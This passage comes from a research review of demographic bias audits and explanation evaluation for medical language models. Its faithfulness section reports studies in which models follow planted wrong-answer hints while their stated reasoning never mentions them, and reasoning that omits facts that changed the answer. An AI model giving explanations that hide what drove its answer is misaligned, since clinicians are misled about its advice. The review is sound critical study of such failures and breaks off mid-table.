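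Which patient characteristic an audit varies matters at least as much. Jarrett and colleagues, using a single design, found harmful effects of homelessness and psychiatric history but not of race. The pain audit varied only race and sex, so its results don't contradict what Omar and colleagues found about income or gender identity. Comparing only similar audits removes much of the apparent conflict, but the race differences that Lee and colleagues found remain.

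Random variation explains part of some high flip rates. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the identical prompt. The lowest flip rate in their triage audit, 9.9%, is well within the range of instability floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured (2.5% to 23.7%), though those measurements were for other models and simpler decisions. The highest rate, 43.8%, is much harder to attribute to chance. Chance also can't easily explain why most of DeepSeek-V3.1's flips gave the woman the less urgent level.

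Added words that have nothing to do with disadvantage can also change a model's answers. GPT-OSS 120B gave identical answers in five runs of every case in the children's triage audit, so its 53% was not random variation. But Qwen2.5 7B, which was just as stable, changed 19% of its answers when the added phrase said only that the patient spoke English, and 26% when it said that the patient needed an interpreter. The changes mostly lowered the urgency for English speakers and mostly raised it for patients who needed an interpreter. This difference in direction is better evidence of an effect of language than either percentage.

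In the pain audit, it made little difference whether researchers stated a patient's race or implied it with a name. All six differences that remained significant after the narrower correction came from stated labels, but the typical gap between Black and White patients' pain scores was tiny with either cue, at 0.03 points with labels and 0.02 with names. The choice of cue can change which results are significant, but it can't make these gaps as large as the effects that other audits report.

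The format of the question can have a larger effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planned 36 comparisons of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions in which only the person's name changed. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the model to rank people instead of rating them changed its decisions about as much as changing the names did. The pain audit allowed only short answers in a fixed format, which may have left less room for bias. Experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's replies in a palliative care study that used questions written to provoke it. The free-text replies may have exposed the bias, or the questions may have caused it.

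The number of cases affects what an audit can detect. With enough of them, even Llama's gap of 0.06 urgency levels was statistically significant, though it would rarely matter to a patient. A study with few cases can miss an important effect. The first part of the pain audit had six, too few to reliably detect an odds ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance of getting an opioid to 60%. Liu, Zheng and colleagues collected 45,600 answers about diagnosis and treatment, but these concerned only 19 cases.

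Young and Matthews cite reviews of 38 and 92 studies that call bias pervasive. Large numbers of comparisons also affect such descriptions, because a team that tests many groups and decisions will often find at least one significant difference. The number of studies that report any bias therefore overstates how much the studies agree.

### Changed answers and changed explanations

Exam questions have a known answer, so researchers can tell whether a changed answer is also worse. FairMedQA (2025) used 4,806 pairs of questions written from 801 vignettes, with only the patient's group differing within a pair. It found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups across 12 models, as Young and Matthews report.

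In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (September 2026) looked at explanations as well as answers. They put a short description of a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman before each of 150 MedQA questions. Six models answered every version: GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, MedGemma 27B, OpenBioLLM 8B and a 32B DeepSeek R1 model. The model's answer differed from its answer to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

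That percentage includes random variation, so it is not a measure of bias. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which allows their answers to vary. Purkayastha and colleagues ran each original question ten times but did not compare the flips with how often those runs disagreed. If a model gave one answer 89% of the time and a second answer the other 11%, two runs would disagree about 20% of the time even with the patient unchanged.

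The overall figure of 20.3% is also uncertain. The rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM and average 36%. Every model answered the same number of questions, so the overall figure should equal that average, but it is far lower.

The added descriptions also made some questions nonsensical. Unless a question opened with a recognisable description of the patient, the software made the patient 45 years old. One question about double vision began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". A model might reasonably change its answer to such a question because it could no longer tell who the patient was.

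The researchers used software to compare the meaning of the seven explanations for each question. A score of 0 means they are identical. MedGemma averaged 0.17 and OpenBioLLM averaged 0.46. The explanations changed, even in some cases where the answer stayed the same. But a model that varies its answers also varies its wording, and the researchers didn't calculate the score for seven explanations of one unchanged question.

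They also had GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, compare each explanation with the original and report stereotypes. It reported one in 3,128 of the 5,400 comparisons, or 58%. It classed 24 as clinically dangerous, and 1,932 fitted none of the named categories, which included assumptions about lifestyle and mental health. In the double vision case, MedGemma switched to the same new answer for four of the six patients. GPT-4o mini reported a stereotype for only two of them, a White man and a Black woman. Those reports rested partly on the assumption that the patient's group must have caused the new diagnosis.

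No clinician checked these reports. The model judges in Rwanda, by contrast, reported almost no demographic bias. Model judges can evidently report far too little or far too much bias, depending on the model and the instructions. The flagged explanations are worth showing to human reviewers, but the 58% doesn't indicate how often the models stereotyped patients.

Biased judgements can also appear outside explanations of a diagnosis. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues asked the Chinese models to assess patients' needs, the models judged that patients with more education, higher incomes or health insurance had healthier relationships with other people. A doctor who read such a judgement in a summary might treat the patient differently even if the model's diagnosis was correct.

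### Few audits measure what happens to patients

Most audits use invented vignettes or exam questions. Others, such as those by Lee and colleagues and by Young and Matthews, use real emergency records, but they still measure bias by comparing one model output with another. Lee and colleagues assume that race and sex should never change a patient's urgency level, though they acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. Without an outcome or a reliable diagnosis, researchers can't tell which of two urgency levels was wrong.

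*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* uses a stronger design. Researchers took the notes of 50 consecutive patients with diagnosed cardiovascular disease and made a male and a female version of each. GPT-4o then listed possible diagnoses 100 times for every version. Because the researchers knew the diagnosis, they could check whether the model missed it more often when the notes described a woman. But every patient had cardiovascular disease, so the design can't show whether women would get more false alarms. The sample is also small, since the 10,000 answers come from only 50 patients.

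Of the audits described here, only the one by Jarrett and colleagues connects changes in triage to patients' outcomes, and none followed clinicians as they acted on a model's advice. A nurse might correct or accept a biased urgency level, and experiments have shown that biased models can mislead clinicians. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, hospital pilots to measure the real-world impact were still only planned when Omar and colleagues published their study of 1.7 million answers in April 2025.

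## What makes an explanation informative, and how has medical language research measured it?

A nurse is more likely to correct a wrong urgency level if the explanation next to it shows what went wrong. An explanation can read well and still fail to do that. Four properties need separate measurement:

- A plausible explanation convinces the reader.
- A faithful explanation reports what in fact drove the model's answer.
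- An informative explanation tells the reader something about the answer, or its correctness, that the answer alone does not.
- A useful explanation leads the reader to a better decision than they would have made without it.

### Four explanations of one recommendation

In the chest pain case, the model advised the man to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although his last episode came on at rest and lasted twenty-five minutes. Suppose the model gave this answer because he said he has no pain now, and would otherwise have sent him to hospital. A doctor reading the recommendation could get any of these explanations.

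| Explanation | Property it has | Why it lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| "His overall picture is stable and fits this level of urgency." | Plausible | It sounds right but gives no actual reason. |
| A printout of the model's internal values | Faithful | It records the calculation, but no doctor can interpret it. |
| "The pain at rest lasted twenty-five minutes, so he can wait." | Informative | It exposes the error, but it is unconvincing, omits the real cause and comes too late for a doctor who has already called an ambulance. |
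| "Because of his symptoms." | Useful | It says almost nothing, so the doctor rereads the message and notices the pain at rest. |

How useful an explanation is depends on the reader as well as the text. The sentence about pain at rest could save the man's life if the doctor had missed that episode. The paragraph the model wrote in the original case, about tightness that comes with effort and passes with rest, is plausible and informative. It lets a careful doctor see which episode the model left out. But it would be unfaithful here, because it doesn't mention the remark that drove the answer.

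Clinicians want more than one of these properties. Those interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and wanted the reasons to match evidence-based practice. They also wanted "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". These wishes can conflict, because reasons that always match accepted practice help clinicians justify a decision but do little to warn them when the model is wrong.

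### Snippets that support a diagnosis code

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, asked a physician to judge how informative explanations were. Their models read discharge summaries from intensive care patients and assigned the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. The main model, CAML, is a neural network that gives each part of the text a weight for each code. The models couldn't write reasons, so each explanation was a snippet of the summary containing the four words that a method ranked highest for the code and the five words on either side.

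The physician judged 100 predicted codes. For each one, he saw the code, its description and snippets from four methods, without the methods' names. He selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could also mark any of these as "highly informative". The first column of counts seems to include the snippets counted in the second.

| Method | Informative, out of 100 | Highly informative, out of 100 |
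|---|---|---|
| Matching the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Simpler neural network | 36 | 13 |

The description-matching method finds the words in the summary that most resemble the code's official description. It uses no prediction model, so its snippets can't be faithful to one, yet the physician selected them about as often as CAML's. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers excluded cases in which the summary and the description shared no words (about 12% of the test set). The ratings measure only whether a snippet looks like good evidence for the code, not whether the model used it.

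Matching words can also select irrelevant passages. Given a code for systolic heart failure, this method picked a passage saying that the patient's "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal". The physician rejected that passage and rated one about systolic dysfunction as highly informative.

The results have been hard to reproduce. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, obtained the physician's ratings, but the record of which method produced each snippet was missing, so they rebuilt the methods to work it out. CAML's count rose from 46 to 54, and the simpler neural network's rose from 36 to 46.

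Wood-Doughty and colleagues then trained software to imitate the physician's ratings so that they could rate new snippets. On codes left out of its training, its ratings matched his 61% of the time, while calling every snippet uninformative would have matched about 58% of the time. Both papers therefore rely on one physician's opinion of 100 codes, and neither can show whether another physician would have agreed.

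### Overlap with an expert's explanation

Once models could write their own reasons, researchers began to compare them with reasons written by experts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore uses an older language model to compare word meanings, so synonyms can count toward the score.

Neither score depends directly on whether the reasoning is sound. For example, "He can wait, because the pain came on at rest" and "He can't wait, because the pain came on at rest" share almost every word. Another problem, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, is that if the right answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that supports A will resemble the expert's more closely than one that supports the model's choice.

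*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such scores track human judgement. The researchers collected 1,524 difficult cases from *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenge series and 308 exam-style questions from Medbullets, a study site for medical students, all with explanations written by experts. They gave seven models the correct answers and asked them to explain why each was better than the alternatives.

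People with a master's or doctoral degree in medicine or health care then rated explanations of 30 Medbullets questions, with three ratings for each. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) scored 3.35 for completeness and PaLM 2 2.67, apparently out of 5, but the two were almost equal on correctness and relevance. The table shows how four of the 11 automatic scores correlated with the ratings of GPT-4's explanations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

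| Automatic score | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Consistency with the question | 0.00 | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Coherence, scored by a model judge | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

With 30 explanations, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.36 to be distinguishable from zero. Only the correlation of −0.37 meets that threshold, and since the study reports 33 correlations, one or two could do so by chance. The negative values therefore don't establish that explanations closer to the expert's are less complete. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, since the true correlation between ROUGE-L and correctness could be as high as 0.35. But these results don't justify using overlap in place of human raters.

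Overlap scores can at least detect an explanation that has failed completely. MedAlpaca, a small medical model, often copied parts of the question instead of explaining the answer. It scored 0.11 on ROUGE-L, while the other six models scored between 0.30 and 0.33. But MedAlpaca ranked first on the consistency score, because copied text is perfectly consistent with its source.

Giving the models the correct answers made their explanations easier to compare, but it removed the cases that matter most for safety, where the model's answer is wrong. The study therefore can't show how a fluent defence of a wrong diagnosis would score on any of these measures.

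### Can a reader predict the model's answer?

A different approach is to measure simulatability, the extent to which an observer can predict a model's answers. Researchers give the observer the question, with or without the explanation, and measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. The observer can be a person but is usually another language model.

An explanation can pass this test just by revealing the answer, which researchers call leakage. For example, "He should see a doctor within two days because he needs to be seen within two days" makes the answer easy to predict but gives no reason for it. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human-written explanations in one widely used dataset and 97% in another leak the answer, so discarding them all would leave few to study.

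Instead, their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score separates the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. Within each group, they calculate the explanation's effect:

effect = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

LAS = (effect in the leaking group + effect in the non-leaking group) / 2

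Suppose that 80 of 100 triage explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 50% to 95%. The other 20 raise it from 50% to 60%. The plain average effect is 0.38, mostly because of the leaking explanations. LAS gives both groups equal weight, so its score is only 0.275.

Leakage also occurs in medical explanations. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) used sentences from radiologists' reports as examples of how to explain a chest X-ray diagnosis. About 15% of the sentences contained no evidence that the labelling software could identify. Some gave evidence of a kind the software didn't cover, but others, such as "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema," only restated the diagnosis. The researchers removed both kinds before training their system.

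WeNLEX is also one of the few medical projects to measure simulatability, using a model instead of a human observer. General language research still often makes this substitution, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026). It makes large tests practical, but a model may pick up on wording that a doctor would ignore, or miss an implication that would be obvious to a doctor.

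*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on people, using text and tables of data. Users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's behaviour. The methods were older and the tasks weren't clinical, but this finding is a good reason to be careful with studies that measure only how much clinicians like an explanation.

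A more basic limitation of simulatability in medicine is that a doctor can already see the model's answer and needs to know whether it is right. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a version closer to this need, in which the observer predicts the model's answers to related questions. After reading that the man can wait because his tightness passes with rest, a doctor would expect the model to send a patient with pain at rest to hospital. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the doctor about how the model behaves. An explanation that only restates the first answer is also much less help in predicting the second.

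### Information beyond a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much an explanation adds to a sentence that merely restates the question and answer. They train two language models as evaluators. One sees only the restatement, and the other sees the restatement and the explanation. Each gives a probability for the answer that the model chose:

REV = log P(answer | restatement and explanation) − log P(answer | restatement)

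A positive score means the explanation supports the answer with new information. Zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it points away from the answer.

In the chest pain case, the answer is the 24-to-48-hour level. Suppose the first evaluator gives it a probability of 0.50 after reading only the restatement. These invented probabilities show how four explanations would score using natural logarithms.

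| Explanation added | Probability of the model's answer | REV |
|---|---|---|
| He should be seen in a day or two. | 0.50 | 0 |
| The tightness comes with effort and passes with rest. | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Last night's pain came on at rest and lasted 25 minutes. | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Last night's pain was brief and settled by itself. | 0.90 | 0.59 |

A false statement that makes dangerous advice look safe scores highest, and the fact that means the man should go to hospital scores lowest. Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't check facts and can score an explanation of a wrong answer well. They recommend using it alongside accuracy.

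In their own results, GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly, and LaMDA, an older Google model, answered 59%. The average REV was 0.92 for GPT-3's chains of thought and 0.99 for LaMDA's, so the less accurate model's reasoning supported its answers at least as well. For both models, the scores were similar whether the answer was right or wrong. A doctor who trusted explanations with high REV would therefore be no better at spotting errors.

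REV has an advantage over measures based on accuracy, such as LAS. On 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while LAS swapped two of them.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, later found a serious flaw in this approach. The restatement contains the answer, so an evaluator may learn to copy it. The first probability is then close to 1, and no explanation can raise it much. Their comparison used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Their own measure, RORA, finds words that give away the answer and trains the evaluator to ignore them. The scores below are comparable only within a column.

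| Explanation | REV | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts from human writers | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.145 | Undefined | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | Undefined | 0.038 |

REV scored the bare answer above the human writers' facts, the mistake it was meant to prevent. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because the non-leaking group is empty. RORA scored the facts highest whether or not they came with the answer. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, whereas REV ranked the weakest model first.

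REV does not appear to have been applied to diagnosis or treatment. The closest use is in a study of rewriting negative thoughts more positively. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) used REV to measure whether a series of questions and answers about a thought contained information that helped predict the rewritten version. The average score was positive on all three datasets, which shows that the questions and answers helped with the rewriting, but not that they would help a therapist or patient judge the result.

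Applying REV to hospital records would also require a difficult choice about how much of the record to include in the restatement, since a patient's record doesn't fit into one sentence the way a commonsense question does. If the restatement leaves out last night's chest pain, an explanation that copies that detail from the record is scored as adding new information. If the restatement includes everything, an explanation that points out the one important fact scores low, even though a busy doctor may need that.

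### Clinicians' ratings of model explanations

Recent medical studies usually ask clinicians for their opinion of a model's explanations. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, trained small models to predict which of ten diseases a patient would have at the next hospital visit. The models were trained on chains of thought that GPT-4o had written with the help of a database of medical relationships. Two raters, a professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student, then compared explanations from the trained Llama 3.1 8B with those from the original. They judged 115 cases between them without knowing which model had written each explanation.

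The raters preferred the trained model's explanation for clarity in 96.5% of cases, for coverage of relevant evidence in 94.8% and for correctness in 98.3%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the raters also saw what had happened to the patient. Training had raised the model's accuracy from 47% to about 85%, so the raters often chose between an explanation for a correct prediction and one for a wrong prediction. They may have preferred the prediction as much as the reasoning. The original model was also a weak baseline, and a comparison with a stronger model would test the explanations better.

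Both raters judged 55 of the cases so the researchers could measure agreement. But the paper prints symbols such as κ_clar where the kappa values should be, so readers can't tell how much the raters agreed. Readers would also need the raw counts, because kappa can be very low when both raters nearly always choose the same model.

The way the training explanations were produced is another reason not to treat these preferences as evidence of faithfulness. The researchers gave GPT-4o the patient's real outcome, told it to reason as if it didn't know the outcome, and kept only the explanations that reached the correct conclusion. The trained model therefore learned from reasons written to fit a known result, which tends to make explanations plausible whether or not they are faithful.

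Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, used more raters but fewer cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) read transcripts of people describing a picture, scored seven aspects of their language and thinking, and quoted passages to support each score. Eight speech-language pathologists rated their agreement with its explanations of ten transcripts, giving an average of 3.99 out of 5.

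These raters also saw each person's diagnosis and cognitive test score. Knowing that someone has Alzheimer's disease can make an explanation of their symptoms seem more convincing. Even so, average agreement was lower for the six people with probable Alzheimer's disease (about 3.8) than for the four healthy people (about 4.3).

Xu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.63 and call the differences between raters moderate. The published spread of ratings suggests that this figure measures the reliability of the eight raters' average rating. For a single rater, it would probably be between 0.1 and 0.2, so one pathologist's rating of one explanation is very unreliable.

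The raters' comments are more useful than the average rating because they describe faults that a developer could fix and a clinician could learn to watch for. Claude treated casual forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment. It marked people down for not describing what the characters in the picture were thinking, although the instructions had only asked them what they could see. It also sometimes missed serious problems with the order of events.

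### What reasoning rubrics leave out

Detailed rubrics could make such judgements more consistent. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) surveys existing rubrics, including ones that medical schools use to assess trainees' notes. The October 2026 revision divides clinical reasoning into six parts and finds that no single rubric or benchmark covers all of them.

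| Part of clinical reasoning | Current coverage |
|---|---|
| Summarising the patient's problem | Fairly good, mostly through tools designed for trainees |
| Weighing possible diagnoses and treatments | Fairly good |
| Combining information over time | One main benchmark, which doesn't test whether a later record overrides an earlier one |
| Changing the answer when a key fact changes | One benchmark of paired cases in maternal and child health |
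| Expressing the right amount of uncertainty | Some early tests, none for records in which the uncertainty changes over time |
| Giving reasons that reflect how the model reached its answer | One small clinical study |

The gap in the third row matters for the man with chest pain. For three days his tightness had passed with rest, but then one episode began while he was resting, which changed how urgently he needed care. A rubric could reward a model for listing these events in the right order even if its explanation did not treat the last episode as overriding the earlier pattern.

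Many rubrics also give serious and minor omissions the same weight. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a 2026 test by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. An unweighted score would hide much of this difference. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend capping the total score when an answer omits something critical, so that clear writing can't make up for failing to send the patient to hospital.

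None of the six parts covers whether an explanation gives the reader information that the answer doesn't. A rubric can give full marks to a complete and correct explanation that a specialist already knows, and mark down a clumsy sentence that reveals the model's mistake. The survey also leaves out research on whether decision support changes what clinicians do, so it can't show which of these rubrics, if any, identify useful explanations.

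One reviewer selected the sources and did not keep a full record of the searches, so the survey may have missed some relevant tools. Its conclusion that faithfulness is the weakest area is still convincing, because it follows from how rubrics work. Medical schools' tools rely on trainees' notes broadly reflecting their thinking. Graders can use a rubric to check whether a model's written reasons are correct and complete, but they need an experiment on the model to test whether those reasons affected its answer.

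## Do the stated reasons reflect what drove the answer?

Researchers test faithfulness from outside by changing what a model reads and checking whether its answer and explanation change to match. Suppose the model tells the man with chest pain that he can wait a day or two because his tightness passes with rest. A researcher could test that reason in several ways:

- Delete the sentence about rest from his message. If that reason drove the answer, the advice should change.
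- Change the fact, so that the tightness continues after he stops climbing. The explanation should take account of the new fact, and the advice should probably change.
- Add a hint, such as "my brother-in-law is a nurse and says it can wait". If the hint changes the advice, a faithful explanation would mention it.

None of these tests needs access to the model's internal calculations, so they also work on commercial systems.

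### Removing the cited evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed an early form of the removal test for models that explain a prediction by highlighting words in the text. They remove the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the highlighted words)

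sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | highlighted words alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its words should lower the model's confidence. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should produce nearly the same confidence as the full text. Suppose the model gives the 24-to-48-hour level a probability of 0.80 after reading the man's whole message, 0.50 without the highlighted sentence about rest, and 0.75 with only that sentence. Comprehensiveness is then 0.30 (0.80 − 0.50) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.80 − 0.75). A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words raised the model's confidence.

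For one of the seven ERASER datasets, doctors read articles about randomised trials and marked the passages that show whether a treatment worked. Attention weights, which a neural network assigns to words as it processes them, matched the doctors' marks far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the highest weights barely changed the model's confidence (a comprehensiveness score of −0.002), so the model didn't seem to depend on them. The model was also poor at the task, so it may not have depended much on any passage.

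Chatbots usually give an answer without its probability, so newer studies count how often the answer changes. This misses smaller effects, because a removal that cuts the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 would usually leave the answer the same.

### Three commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) reports removal and hint tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. In the removal test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, asked the question again, and called the step causal if the answer changed.

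| Model | Correct at first | Removals that changed the answer | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Afolabi and colleagues call the last column the rescue rate. It is higher than the column before it, so they conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which would suggest that the models made up their reasons afterwards. But each rescue rate is based only on the questions that model got wrong (8 for ChatGPT-5, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini). For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance.

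The comparison is also misleading because the two columns have such different bases. Across 100 questions, an average removal would make about five of ChatGPT-5's right answers wrong and only two or three of its wrong answers right. The numbers would be about nine and two for Claude, and eight and two for Gemini. Removing evidence therefore did more harm than good for every model, as one would expect if the evidence mattered at least a little. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo call this study the closest existing partial solution to the faithfulness gap. They write that removals helped about as often as they harmed, but these counts don't support that either.

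The finding that only about 10% of removals changed the answer is more reliable, but some of those changes could be random variation. Afolabi and colleagues ran the models at their default settings and don't report how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated with nothing removed.

In the hint test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. These are the results when the hint was wrong.

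| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint test gives much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removal test. The wrong hint changed 72 of ChatGPT-5's 100 answers, and none of its explanations mentioned the hint. Claude followed the hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so it was no more resistant when it was open about it. The software detected mentions by searching for set phrases containing the word "hint", so it could have missed subtler ones, although spot checks by hand found no errors.

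It isn't very surprising that a model trained to follow instructions follows a line that states the correct answer, but clinical notes contain similar suggestions, such as the words "probably reflux" in a referral letter. If a model adopts the letter's diagnosis but gives only textbook reasons for it, the reader could mistake the answer for a second opinion.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a less direct cue, showing each model three example questions whose correct answer was always B. When B was wrong for the next question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time, so there was no influence to report in the explanations. In a 2023 study, a similar cue cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%.

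### Five physicians and ten lay raters

In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 posts from Reddit's AskDocs, without knowing which model wrote each answer. All scores are out of 5.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) | Actionability (laypeople) |
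|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT-5, while the laypeople found it the hardest to understand. ChatGPT-5 answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to follow. The laypeople ranked the models on actionability in the same order as the physicians did, which is an exception to Afolabi and colleagues' claim that laypeople barely distinguished between the models.

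The paper describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians just read the answers, so they could judge only how plausible and correct the text was. The ratings are also noisy. The intraclass correlation was about 0.5 for each group's average rating, which implies roughly 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single layperson.

### Changing a clinical fact

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues edited facts in questions from four medical benchmarks. They changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports" into "does not report", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", which made it a different illness. Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and answered with the same drug.

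The audit covers 14 models, but the main result comes from the 11 open-weight ones, because the researchers didn't save the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the 11 are small models from 2023 and 2024. The table divides 10,615 edited cases by what happened to the reasoning and the answer.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
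| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu, Gao and colleagues emphasise the 72.9% figure, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. It ranged from 26% for Meditron 7B to 96% for BioMistral 7B. The software that searched for mentions made many mistakes, but the overall rate was similar, at 74.3%, when a language model judged the text by its meaning.

This rate doesn't show that 73% of the explanations were unfaithful. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and agreed in 98.5% of cases that the original answer was still right or at least arguable. So keeping the answer was usually reasonable, and a short explanation can reasonably leave out a fact that doesn't change the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues argue that good clinical reasoning should include the change anyway, which is a fair standard for a careful doctor but stricter than faithfulness requires.

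The 16.6% is more worrying, because in these cases the new fact changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They make up 85% of the cases in which the answer changed. Random variation can't explain much of this, because the models always chose the most likely next word.

The researchers also altered the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers or inserting irrelevant sentences, then had the models continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. Nine of the models also did about as well when they answered without any written reasoning (a median difference of 0.4 percentage points). Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling the reasoning unfaithful, and that decorative reasoning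 could still help a reader check the answer.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used a more demanding edit to test models that match patients to clinical trials. The researchers took patients whom a model had rejected and rewrote their records so that the model's stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. The models reversed their decisions in only 48.9% to 65.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, and GPT-5's was 59.5%. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of these edits valid. Even if none of the invalid edits led to a reversal, the rate for valid ones would be only about 61% to 81%. Many of the stated reasons were therefore incomplete at best, and a doctor who corrected the problem the model named would often get the same rejection again.

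### Are accurate or consistent answers more faithful?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (September 2026) argue in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that high accuracy and giving the same answer every time are both misleading signs that a model's explanations can be trusted. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on either sign to avoid such tests. They used the same six models and the same number of MedQA questions as in their study of demographic shifts in explanations. Each model named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed mentions of one concept at a time from the question.

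Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. Answers also changed less often on questions where a model gave the same answer in most of ten repeated runs (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct, consistent answers through shortcuts and then make up reasons.

Random variation is a simpler possible explanation for these patterns. When a model is unsure, its answers are wrong more often and vary more between identical runs, so they would score as more "faithful" even if the removals had no effect.

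We can estimate how much this matters from the published consistency figures. If a model gives its most common answer in 92% of runs, two runs on the same input must give different answers at least 8% of the time. The table compares this minimum with the measured effect of removing a concept.

| Model | Minimum disagreement between identical runs | Answer changed after a removal |
|---|---|---|
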